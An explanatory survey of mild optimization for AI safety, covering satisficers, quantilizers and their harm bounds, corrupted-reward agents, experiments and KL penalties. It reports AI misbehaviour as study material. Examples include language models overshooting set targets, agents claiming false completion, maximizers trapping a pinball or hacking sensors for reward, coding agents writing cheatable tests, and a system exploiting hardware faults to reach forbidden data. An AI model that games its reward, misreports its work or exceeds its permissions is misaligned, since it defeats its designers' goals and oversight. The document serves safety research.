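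Because many policies meet the same aspiration, the designer can use further safety criteria to choose between them. Dima and colleagues propose several, including "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. They advise against maximizing or minimizing any criterion, because that could bring back the original problem. They suggest that the agent instead choose at random, with safer-looking actions more likely.

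An aspiration can also be a range of probabilities. If the designer asks for a probability of success between 0.95 and 1, the agent begins as an ordinary satisficer. Its ranges can narrow as it goes along, and it then avoids maximizing in some cases where a satisficer wouldn't. An upper limit of 0.97 would rule out searching for a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success from the start. But if the easiest safe plan succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, the agent would have to fail on purpose about 3 percent of the time to stay within the range.

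The guarantee covers only the quantities that the designer included, and only in a finite world that the agent models correctly and in which it can never return to an earlier state. The aspiration alone doesn't prevent the agent from building a powerful machine that keeps the number of apples exactly right, so the additional criteria have to provide much of the safety.

### Bounded targets in experiments

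*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep to targets that they should not exceed. It used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each ten times for 100 steps in each of four simple simulations. In one, the model had to keep a single, randomly changing quantity near a target. At each step, the model could add to the quantity or do nothing. It received a small reward for whatever it added and a much larger penalty whenever the quantity strayed more than 10 from the target.

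Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, each with its own target, they often did well for a while and then pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, but then kept adding to the second quantity and finished 227 above the target.

In another run, GPT-4o mini kept adding until the second quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. At step 99 it added 325, which earned a reward of 325 and a penalty of about 110,000. The model was lowering its own score and could see the rewards and penalties at every step, so it was not behaving like a maximizer that had found a loophole. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been repeating their own recent actions, or falling back on a habit of treating more as better.

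The reported results are selected runs rather than overall failure rates, so they show that runaway behavior can happen but not how often. Both models are also much weaker than current ones. Still, the models did not always stop at a clearly stated upper limit, even when exceeding it worsened their scores.

Agents can also stop too soon. *Push Your Agent* (2026) defines tasks in which an agent must complete a set number of items, such as fixing 50 faults in a program. It distinguishes stopping early from claiming to have finished when the count is too low. A run passes if the agent completes at least the required number, so an agent that fixes 500 faults also passes. A test of whether agents respect bounded goals would have to check both for stopping too soon and for doing too much.

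## How a quantilizer chooses, and what is guaranteed

A satisficer may pick any plan that meets its threshold, so its safety depends on which plans it considers first. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer specifies both where the plans come from and how the system picks among them. With both specified, one can prove a limit on the system's expected harm, even if nobody knows what the harm might be.

### The procedure

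A quantilizer needs a reference distribution, a proxy score and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It works in four steps:

1. Take a reference distribution over actions, such as how likely a competent person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by proxy score, from highest to lowest.
3. Go down the ranking until the actions so far have a total reference probability of q, and discard the rest.
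4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

The top 10 percent means 10 percent of the probability, not of the number of actions. If people choose any of a thousand exotic plans only once in a million tries, those plans together make up a millionth of the probability, however high they score.

When q is 1, the quantilizer samples from the reference distribution. As q shrinks toward 0, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that have nonzero probability under that distribution.

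The cut rarely falls exactly between two actions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines the threshold as the lowest score M for which the chance that a reference action scores above M is at most q. Every action above the threshold gets its reference probability divided by q, and the action at the threshold gets the remaining probability. Taylor and Carey put tied actions in an arbitrary order. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) instead divides the remaining probability among the actions tied at the threshold, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

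*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A language model answers a prompt with one of three outputs. An output's true acceptability is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy score gives 60 percent weight to true acceptability and 40 percent to an irrelevant feature, which is high in the third output.

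| Output | Reference probability | Proxy score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

In ordinary use, the proxy correlates well with true acceptability (0.88), but a maximizer always picks the third output, which is the worst.

Now take a quantilizer with q = 0.5. The third output ranks highest and uses up 0.02 of the 0.5. The first output fills the remaining 0.48, and the second drops out. Dividing by 0.5 gives the third output a 4 percent chance and the first a 96 percent chance, so the expected acceptability is 0.04 × 0.4 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.88. The same arithmetic for other values of q gives:

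| System | Chance of the third output | Expected proxy score | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (q = 1) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| q = 0.25 | 8% | 0.622 | 0.86 |
| q = 0.05 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

As q falls, true acceptability peaks at q = 0.51, just after the second output drops out, and is lower than the reference's once q is below about 0.064. The proxy score keeps rising as q falls, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

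### Quantilizing with samples

A designer will rarely have a list of all possible actions and their probabilities, but she may be able to draw samples. If she draws 1,000 actions from the reference, ranks them by score and picks one of the best ten at random, she has approximated a quantilizer with q = 0.01. She could also estimate the threshold score once and then draw actions until one beats it, which takes about 1/q draws on average.

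Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests drawing the samples from a language model prompted to describe how a good person would carry out the task. But finding an action in the top millionth of the distribution takes about a million samples, and Jermyn doubts that this can compete with training a larger model for longer.

### The guarantee

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the reference distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The procedure either discards an action or multiplies its probability by at most 1/q, so for every action

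Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy misses. It can be anything as long as it is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) E_D[c].

A quantilizer's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference distribution. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it gave the limit as 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The same inequality limited the harm from unnatural burritos, where log₂(1/q) is the number of bits of unnaturalness.

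Suppose a human operator's plans for running a factory start a fire once in 100,000 tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses among such plans will start a fire at most once in 1,000 tries, even if fires raise its proxy score.

The limit doesn't depend on the number of available actions, so a low average error is useful for a quantilizer, though it gives a maximizer almost no protection. If the proxy overrates a million equally likely actions by an average of one millionth, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected overestimate of at most one ten-thousandth. The limit would be the same for a trillion actions with the same average error.

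Sampling doesn't weaken this limit. If a system draws N actions and picks at random among the best m, its expected harm is at most the expected total harm of all N divided by m, which is N/m times the reference's average. With 1,000 draws and a pick from the best ten, the limit is again 100 times the average. Drawing too few samples may produce actions with lower proxy scores than the designer hoped, but it can't raise the limit on harm. The samples must come from the reference itself, though. Carey points out that a system trained to imitate the best demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer, so it may cause more harm than the guarantee allows.

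### Choosing q

Write h for the average hidden cost under the reference distribution. If true value is the proxy score minus the hidden cost, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

E_Q[proxy score] − h/q.

Lowering q raises the expected proxy score but also raises the possible hidden cost. For example, suppose proxy scores under the reference are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and h is 0.02. The expected proxy score is then 1 − q/2, which gives these guarantees:

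| q | Expected proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

The best guarantee comes at q = 0.2. If every action had the same proxy score, the designer would gain nothing from selection and should just imitate the reference. If h were zero, she could safely take the highest-scoring action the reference includes. If the best available guarantee is worse than doing nothing, the system should do nothing.

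All this requires an estimate of h, which is hard to make because h measures the harms the designer left out. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect h to be small. People may forget to mention a possible failure, but they are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make. Someone demonstrating driving may never say that the car must avoid cyclists, but she will almost never hit one.

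A discussion under the post applies the idea to choosing a teacher at random from those whose students' test scores pass some threshold. This works best if only a limited amount of the measured performance is fake. If every teacher already drills students for the test as hard as possible, the reference distribution contains a lot of hidden harm, and no choice of q will remove it.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, using data from a safe policy to work out how aggressively an optimized but untested policy can act.

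### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose the designer wants the expected hidden cost to be at most t times the reference's, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be. Taylor proved that among all rules that meet this requirement, the quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest expected proxy score.

If a rule makes some action more than t times as likely as it is under the reference, and the hidden cost lies entirely in that action, the rule's expected cost is more than t times the reference's. To guarantee that this never happens, whatever the hidden cost is, a rule must cap each action at t times its reference probability. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under those caps by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

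The guarantee depends on drawing the action at random, so it doesn't extend to every way of combining imitation with optimization. Suppose a system instead scores each action partly on the proxy and partly on similarity to what people do, then takes the action with the highest total. It takes that action with certainty, so if people would take it once in a billion tries, the expected hidden cost can be a billion times the reference's. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, each exact action has a reference probability of zero, and Carey notes that the possible loss then has no limit.

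The theorem assumes that the designer knows only the hidden cost's average under the reference. If she knows more, she may be able to do better. In a 2023 question listed on the *Quantilization* page of the online forum LessWrong, Alex Altair asked why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution. In Gans's example, a system that skipped the top 2 percent and drew from the next 49 percent would always choose the first output, for an acceptability of 0.9.

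But that requires knowing that the bad actions are in the top 2 percent. A designer who skips the top 1 percent and draws from the next 10 percent still has to allow for a tenfold increase in hidden cost, because the bad actions may all lie within the part she kept. She gives up some of the proxy score without improving the worst case.

The theorem also assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so the proxy may overrate actions but never underrate them. Without this assumption, hidden benefits could cancel out hidden harms in the average. Suppose nine in ten of the reference's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the tenth has a hidden harm of 9. The average hidden cost is zero, so the reference looks harmless. But if the harmful tenth has the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks an action with a hidden harm of 9.

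Carey works out the guarantees under other assumptions. If hidden benefits are never larger than some amount b, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but the guarantee weakens by b(1 − q)/q, which is nine times b when q is 0.1. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either maximizing or imitating has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

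Carey doubts that the assumption holds for fully general, autonomous tasks, because ordinary actions can have enormous consequences, good or bad. It is more plausible for a narrow task where the demonstrator already does fairly well and the designer wants something only a few times better.

### In what sense this is under-inclusion

An under-inclusive goal restricts which outcomes count as success. A quantilizer instead restricts which actions the system may take, so it can work with an over-inclusive goal. If an action has zero probability under the reference distribution, the quantilizer will never take it, no matter how high it scores or how good it really is. A brilliant plan that no person would think of is therefore a false negative, like a good pink outside the range the designer wrote down.

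MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer. A badly written goal might reward the system for increasing the rate of some other terminal illness, because fewer people would then get cancer. But people trying to cure cancer hardly ever propose this, so a quantilizer based on their proposals is unlikely to do it.

A quantilizer usually guarantees only that a rare action is unlikely, not that it is impossible, because a distribution learned from human behavior will probably give almost every action some tiny chance. If an action has a reference probability of one in a trillion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it with a probability of at most one in ten billion.

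A quantilizer can tolerate a few mistakes inside the boundary, unlike a maximizer given a narrow goal. In Gans's example, the bad third output remains available at every value of q, and the system still does well as long as q isn't too small. The designer only needs to trust the reference distribution as a whole, not every action in it.

In return, she has to accept some risk. If one in a thousand actions drawn from the reference distribution is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose a disastrous one up to 10 percent of the time. The quantilizer may therefore be too dangerous even when imitating the reference distribution would be safe enough.

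The reference must also be good at the task. If a robot is supposed to make coffee, almost every random sequence of motor commands will fail, so a quantilizer based on random commands would need an extraordinarily small q to succeed, and its guarantee would be worthless. If people steering the robot with a joystick succeed half the time, a quantilizer based on their commands, with q = 0.25 and the ability to recognise success, will succeed every time and cause, on average, at most four times as much unmeasured harm as they do.

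Jermyn argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its reference distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. This is true of the limit on harm, which grows as q falls, but it is too pessimistic about actual results, at least for moderate selection. In Gans's example, setting q = 0.5 doubles the chance of the rare bad output but lowers the chance of an unacceptable result from about 26 percent to 12 percent, because the proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly.

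### A maximizer with few bits of choice

A critic argued in a 2021 LessWrong post that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits. If q is 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits, which is enough to name one item in a list of 1,024. The critic therefore considered quantilizers a failure, since MIRI had already looked at controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and had not been satisfied.

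A maximizer with few bits can match a quantilizer. Suppose it picks the best action from a list of 1,024 random draws from the reference. On average, only about 1 in 1,025 of the reference's actions would score higher than its pick. For a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024, the average is 1 in 2,048. Giving the maximizer one more bit doubles its list and makes the two averages almost the same.

The argument in the other direction uses a reference distribution over computer programs in which a coin flip determines each bit. Each n-bit program then has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the best one makes up at least that fraction of the distribution. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ therefore does at least as well as a maximizer that can write any n-bit program. The original argument allows for a few extra bits, depending on how the programs are encoded, and applies to any set of actions that includes something like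 walking to a computer and typing in a program.

Nobody should trust random programs as a reference distribution, because a fairly short one might do a great deal of damage. If the distribution is instead what people actually do, the number of bits needed to single out an action depends on how rarely people take it. A plan that people would choose once in 10³⁰ tries takes about 100 bits, however short its description, and a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 has only 10 bits.

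The equivalence therefore mostly restates the cap on each action's probability in bits, and it leaves out the reference distribution, which is where the safety comes from. Ten bits used to pick one of 1,024 ordinary investment plans are much less dangerous than ten bits sent directly to a machine that obeys commands. A plain restriction on output limits only the number of bits, while a quantilizer also limits what they can select.

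The equivalence also counts in favor of the restricted maximizer, which has the same limit on expected hidden cost as the quantilizer. If the maximizer chooses from 1,024 fresh random draws, the hidden cost of its choice can't exceed the total for all the draws, so its expected hidden cost is at most 1,024 times the reference's average.

The two may still differ in what they do besides choosing. A maximizer confined to ten bits has an incentive to find other ways to affect the world, such as exploiting faults in its own hardware to change data it has no permission to touch. A program that only draws samples, scores them and picks one at random doesn't search for such ways, unless a powerful optimizer does the scoring.

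The critic has a point about usefulness. If a cure requires a plan that people would produce once in a billion tries, a quantilizer needs about 30 bits of choice to find it reliably. Its limit on hidden harm is then a billion times the reference's average.

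## Where the quantilizer guarantee runs out

The quantilizer guarantee covers a single random draw from a reference distribution whose average hidden harm the designer knows. It weakens when a system makes many choices in a row, when some of people's ordinary actions are disastrous, or when the proxy misses benefits as well as harms.

### Many small decisions

Suppose six particular trades in a row would crash a market, and a human trader would make each of them 1 percent of the time, whatever came before. The human would then cause this crash once in a trillion tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each trade separately can make each one up to ten times as likely, which raises the chance of this crash to as much as one in a million. Each trade stays within its limit, but the limits multiply, so a sequence of n decisions can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely.

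Even a very mild quantilizer has this problem if it makes enough decisions. With q = 0.5, the factor after 100 decisions is about 10³⁰. To keep the factor down to 10, the designer would have to set q at about 0.98, at which point the system would do almost exactly what people do.

The crash becomes that likely only if each harmful trade ranks in the top tenth when its turn comes. This could easily happen if the six trades belong to one very profitable scheme and the proxy is expected profit. The limits don't multiply if each decision does its harm separately, as with the batch of a thousand burritos. Taylor's paper discusses an assumption of this kind, and MIRI acknowledged when announcing the paper that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

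The best reply is to quantilize whole plans. The system ranks complete sequences of six trades, keeps the top tenth by reference probability and draws one. The probability of the crash is then at most one in 100 billion. But the system becomes much less selective, because it can only draw from the best tenth of the plans people would produce, whereas six separate choices at q = 0.1 can pick out a plan that people would produce once in a million tries.

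A system usually can't draw a complete plan in advance, because it has to react to what happens. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests fixing the quantilizer's distribution over whole plans and then drawing one step at a time, each conditional on the steps already taken. Suppose people take some first step 1 percent of the time, and 30 percent of those who take it finish in the top tenth of all plans. The system should take that step with probability 0.01 × 0.3 / 0.1, or 3 percent. This preserves the guarantee for the whole plan, but the system has to estimate how people would continue from every step.

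The designer also has to decide where a plan ends. A system that quantilizes each day's trading as a whole still makes a new choice every morning, so over six days the limits multiply as they did over six trades.

### Agents that learn from faulty rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a sequential version of the problem. Its agent moves between states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each, but in some states the observed reward is false. In one example, a house robot observes the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor.

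No agent can do well in every case without some assumption about which rewards are false. The robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most a fraction c of the states have false rewards. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states are good (for example, at most half have a true reward below 0.5).

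Their quantilizer explores until it has seen every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states pass this threshold, and at most c of them are false, so the expected true reward is at least

δ × (1 − c/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √c, which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √c)². If one state in a thousand has a false reward, this guarantee is about 0.94. Under the same assumptions, agents that maximize observed reward or try to infer the true reward from what they observe can end up with almost no true reward.

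A quantilizer has to randomize over states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues describe a case with a good state and a false one, where a single action leads to the good state and all the others lead to the false one. An agent that mostly maximizes but sometimes acts at random will nearly always end up in the false state, while their quantilizer picks each state half the time.

Quantilizing whole plans runs into the same difficulty. When an agent can't simply stay in a good state, the obvious approach is to draw at random from all the high-scoring policies, meaning complete rules for what to do in each state. If 990 of these policies collect their reward in the shower and only ten earn it legitimately, a random draw will send the robot to the shower 99 percent of the time.

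Everitt and colleagues solve this by grouping policies according to where their rewards come from. Their general agent finds separate sets of states, each of which supplies enough reward to support one policy. It picks a state at random from all these sets and follows the policy which that state's set supports. A policy whose rewards come from many states is more likely to be chosen, and its rewards are very unlikely to all be false. The agent has to evaluate every possible policy first, so Everitt and colleagues offer it only as a theoretical construction. The guarantee is also often weak, because an agent that spends most of its time traveling gets only a little reward from any one state.

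This failure is consistent with Taylor's theorem. Counting all policies equally uses a uniform reference distribution, which nobody has reason to trust. If people hardly ever stand in the shower to collect rewards, a reference distribution based on their plans would give the 990 shower policies little total probability, despite their number.

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple agent on a 25-tile grid. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning is a standard method for learning to maximize observed reward, and softmax is a version that chooses more randomly.

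| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With two goal tiles, an even draw among the three high-scoring tiles would give 0.6, close to what the quantilizers achieved. With one goal tile, an even draw would give 0.45, and the quantilizers fell well short of that at the two higher thresholds. Results also varied widely between runs because an agent that draws the false tile stays there.

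### Disasters in the reference distribution

Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions come from. They are usually based on human behavior, but people sometimes cause catastrophes, and a quantilizer can make those up to 1/q times as common. Suppose a designer can tolerate one catastrophe in a million runs and wants q = 0.01. People doing the same task must then cause no more than one catastrophe in 100 million runs. To establish that by observation with 95 percent confidence, she would need about 300 million human runs without a catastrophe.

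She will have to rely on argument instead. The argument is easy for some disasters, because no human plan comes anywhere near them. Very common mistakes aren't much of a worry either, since people notice them and include them in the goal. The dangerous mistakes are too rare for anyone to have thought of but common enough for selection to find.

A quantilizer might build a maximizer. MIRI argued that it will avoid handing its task to one if such plans are very rare in the reference distribution, but programmers run optimizers every day. If one in a hundred human plans for a scheduling problem involves writing a program to search for the best schedule, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may write such a program every time. That is harmless for a bus timetable but perhaps not for a more open-ended task. Gillen accepts that a quantilizer may build a maximizer or turn itself into one. His best guess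 at a remedy is to penalize plans that would give it much more power than the designer expected.

A reference distribution can also be too narrow. If a model predicts one particular person's behavior and gives 99.9 percent probability to a single action, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will still take that action at least 90 percent of the time. The quantilizer needs a range of reasonable actions to choose from, such as those that many competent people would take.

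Some tasks lie outside the human range, like finding the cure that people would propose once in a billion tries. A reader replying to Altair's 2023 question, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, gave another example, supervising the training of a superhuman AI. A system could build an extraordinary plan from fairly ordinary steps, but then the limits on the steps multiply, as they did with the six trades.

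### Side effects that outlast the task

Ordinary actions can have very large effects in the long run. An email may change who meets whom, which companies survive, and eventually much else. These effects may roughly cancel out on average, but large hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. If those benefits can reach 1,000 times the task's value, the guarantee at q = 0.1 falls by 9,000 times that value and becomes worthless.

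The quantilizer may still be safe. The loss occurs only if the actions with high proxy scores are also the ones with bad long-run effects. There is no obvious reason to expect this of a robot that makes coffee. It is more plausible for a system that scores plans by how much money or computing power they bring in, because plans that bring in a lot of either also tend to have lasting effects on everyone else.

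According to MIRI, Taylor suggested a variant called targeted-impact quantilization. The designer specifies a limited domain in which the system should have a low impact, rather than requiring this for the whole world. This makes the hidden cost easier to estimate, but only for the effects the designer thought to include in the domain.

A quantilizer can also do harm by making useful behavior rarer. Suppose a scientist spends one day in a hundred following up odd results, and most of her important discoveries come from those days. If the proxy counts finished experiments, those days score badly, and even a quantilizer with q = 0.9 may never follow up an odd result.

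### How small to make q

If q is too large, the system chooses mostly mediocre plans, and if q is too small, harmful ones dominate. Suppose 90 percent of the reference's plans are mediocre, with a value of 0.2, and 9.9 percent are good, with a value of 0.8. The proxy scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 0.1 percent are disasters with a value of −10, but the proxy scores them at 1.

| q | Chance of disaster | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
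|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.82 | −0.28 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1.00 | −10 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changes the proxy score, but the true value collapses. Demski and Garrabrant describe q as a knob that appears to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In some cases no setting helps. If the good plans in this example were mediocre too, every value of q below 1 would do worse than imitation.

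Accepting every plan that scores within 10 percent of the best would select only disasters in this example. Capping the proxy score at 0.8 would work better, because the disasters would then tie with the good plans. If the system chooses among tied plans according to their reference probability, the chance of disaster stays at 1 percent however small q becomes. This works because good plans are more common than disasters, so it helps to choose tasks that ordinary methods can complete.

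Gillen proposes calculating q from the proxy's measured reliability. The designer tests the proxy on ordinary plans held out of its training and derives an upper limit on its average error. She then picks the distribution over plans with the highest guaranteed value, meaning its value in the worst case that limit allows.

Taylor had already shown that if the limit is on the average size of the error, the best distribution is always a quantilizer. The largest average error the test allows, k, plays the same role as the average hidden cost did earlier. With proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best choice is q = √(2k), so a k of 0.02 again gives a q of 0.2. The system can optimize harder as its proxy improves. If k is a hundred times smaller, the best q falls to 0.02 and the guaranteed value rises from 0.8 to 0.98.

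Gillen's own version uses a proxy that gives a range of possible values for each plan, and measures how much probability the proxy assigned to the true value. The best distribution then sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring plans because their estimates are too uncertain, which means it is not a quantilizer. This is one answer to Altair's question about cutting off the upper end.

This is an improvement on picking q by hand, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters. If 10,000 test plans show no error, the designer can be 95 percent confident that the average error is below about 0.0003, as long as no error can exceed 1. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected error is then at most about 0.03. But if a value of 0 means the end of civilization and 1 means an excellent result, an expected error of 0.03 could mean a 3 percent chance of that end. The test also requires someone to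 know the true value of each plan.

Limits derived from theory rather than from test data can be very loose. Gillen cites an upper limit of about 16 percent on the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier whose actual error rate was about 1.8 percent. A designer who relied on such a limit would restrict the system far more than necessary.

Readers of Gillen's post pointed out that people will always be tempted to allow a little more optimization. Each extra step seems harmless, and they may discover they have gone too far only after the damage is done. Gillen hopes a calculated q will be harder to tamper with than an arbitrary one.

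### When the proxy misses benefits as well

The quantilizer no longer has the best guarantee if hidden benefits have no limit. Carey combines hidden harms and benefits into one implicit reward, which can be negative or positive. The demonstrations must be adequate, meaning their average implicit reward is at least −k for some known k.

When hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either maximizing or imitating has the best guarantee. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, k = 0.02, and the implicit reward is never below −0.8. A maximizer is guaranteed at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and an imitator at least 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 has an expected proxy score of 0.9, but every action it keeps might have an implicit reward of −0.8, so its guarantee is only 0.1. The demonstrations could still look adequate, because large hidden benefits in the other 80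 percent of actions would offset the harm.

If the implicit reward is never below −0.3, the maximizer's guarantee rises to 0.7 and the quantilizer's to 0.6. Either way, the quantilizer does worse than one of the two extremes. It gives up the hidden benefits of ordinary actions without getting the full benefit of maximizing.

If hidden harms have no limit either, even a small departure from imitating people can be disastrous. Suppose people choose between two actions equally often, and a system picks the first 51 percent of the time. If the implicit reward is −1,000,000 for the first action and +1,000,000 for the second, people average zero and the system averages −20,000.

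These results concern the worst case the assumptions allow. They don't predict what will happen in a typical task, where hidden rewards have no particular tendency to be low for whatever the system chose.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a maximizer could exploit.

| Task | Proxy | True performance | Human demonstrations | What the maximizer did |
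|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | How quickly it reaches the finish | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Average forward lean of a one-legged robot | How long it keeps going and how far it gets | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

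Carey built each quantilizer by training a neural network to imitate the top fraction q of the demonstrations, ranked by proxy score. The reported results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a standard reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01. With larger values of q, they roughly matched it there. They did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

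Only Video Pinball meets the condition for the quantilizer's guarantee, because trapping the ball can lower true performance but never raise it. But the one clear success came in Hopper, which has no such guarantee. Human players in Hopper who leaned further forward also tended to do better, so selecting runs for lean also selected good runs.

The amount of data may explain part of the rest. Setting q to 0.01 leaves about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and about four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not clearly raise even the proxy score, which suggests the networks were not reproducing the selected games very well.

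The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Two of the three tasks used networks with two layers of 20 units, and the results are little evidence about language models that plan and use tools. They do show that improving on imitation can be hard even when improving on a maximizer with a poorly specified goal is easy.

Later work has added more theory than large-scale testing. *AISC team report: soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* describes variations on the original algorithm that a team at AI Safety Camp, a research program, studied in 2023. In a discussion of risk-averse AI on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

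### Whether the cost is worth paying

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that satisficers and quantilizers restrict a system's planning and execution uniformly, which significantly reduces performance. They therefore don't expect the safety gained from this kind of limit to justify the lost performance. *MONA* (2025) adds that quantilization needs a reliable distribution of returns, and that it is hard to judge what counts as good enough.

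Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about training that limits how far ahead a system is rewarded for planning. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. If training rewards it for the final result, it has an incentive to write tests that are easy to cheat. Under the alternative, an overseer rewards the tests for seeming useful, regardless of whether the program later passes them. Experiments with language-model agents found that this can prevent such multi-step cheating. The method restricts one kind of planning but leaves the system free to optimize each step.

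Their verdict on quantilizers is a forecast rather than a measurement. They note that most methods for limiting optimization, other than this one, had not been tried in frontier systems. The forecast seems right for a quantilizer that uses the same q for every task, because it would limit optimization as much on a mathematics problem with a checkable answer as on a plan to reorganize a company. It applies less to Gillen's proposal, which allows more optimization where the proxy is more reliable.

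Theoretical work from 2026 gives designers further reasons to limit optimization, but it doesn't settle whether quantilizers are worth the performance they lose. Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic proxy can pass even a very strict test, but they did not show how likely training is to produce one. Marklund and colleagues proved that some amount of optimization is better than none, without showing how to find the right amount. To judge the trade-off, a designer would need to know how much risk a quantilizer removes, which neither result establishes.

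How much usefulness is lost also depends on what the system is for. Gillen wants it mainly as an assistant for safety research, doing limited jobs such as running an experiment or solving a mathematics problem. An assistant that matches the best tenth of human attempts every time would be useful for many such jobs, and at q = 0.1 its expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of the people it learned from. A company that wants a system to make discoveries no person would make would lose much more by accepting the same limit.

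## Staying close to a reference distribution: KL penalties and best-of-N

Developers of language models limit optimization in two ways that are simpler to apply than a quantilizer. Both start from a reference model that already writes reasonable answers and use a reward model, a network trained on human judgments, to favor answers that score higher. In the first, the KL penalty, the developer trains the model further but penalizes it for moving away from the reference. In the second, best-of-N, the developer leaves the model unchanged, draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Only best-of-N has a guarantee like the quantilizer's.

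### The KL penalty

Write D(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y to some prompt, P(y) for the probability that the trained model gives it, and M(y) for the proxy score. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the answers the trained model gives:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/D(y)).

Natural logarithms give the answer in nats. Training then maximizes

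E_P[M] − β KL(P‖D),

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. At the best possible P, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so M(y) − β log(P(y)/D(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for P(y) gives

P(y) = D(y) e^(M(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

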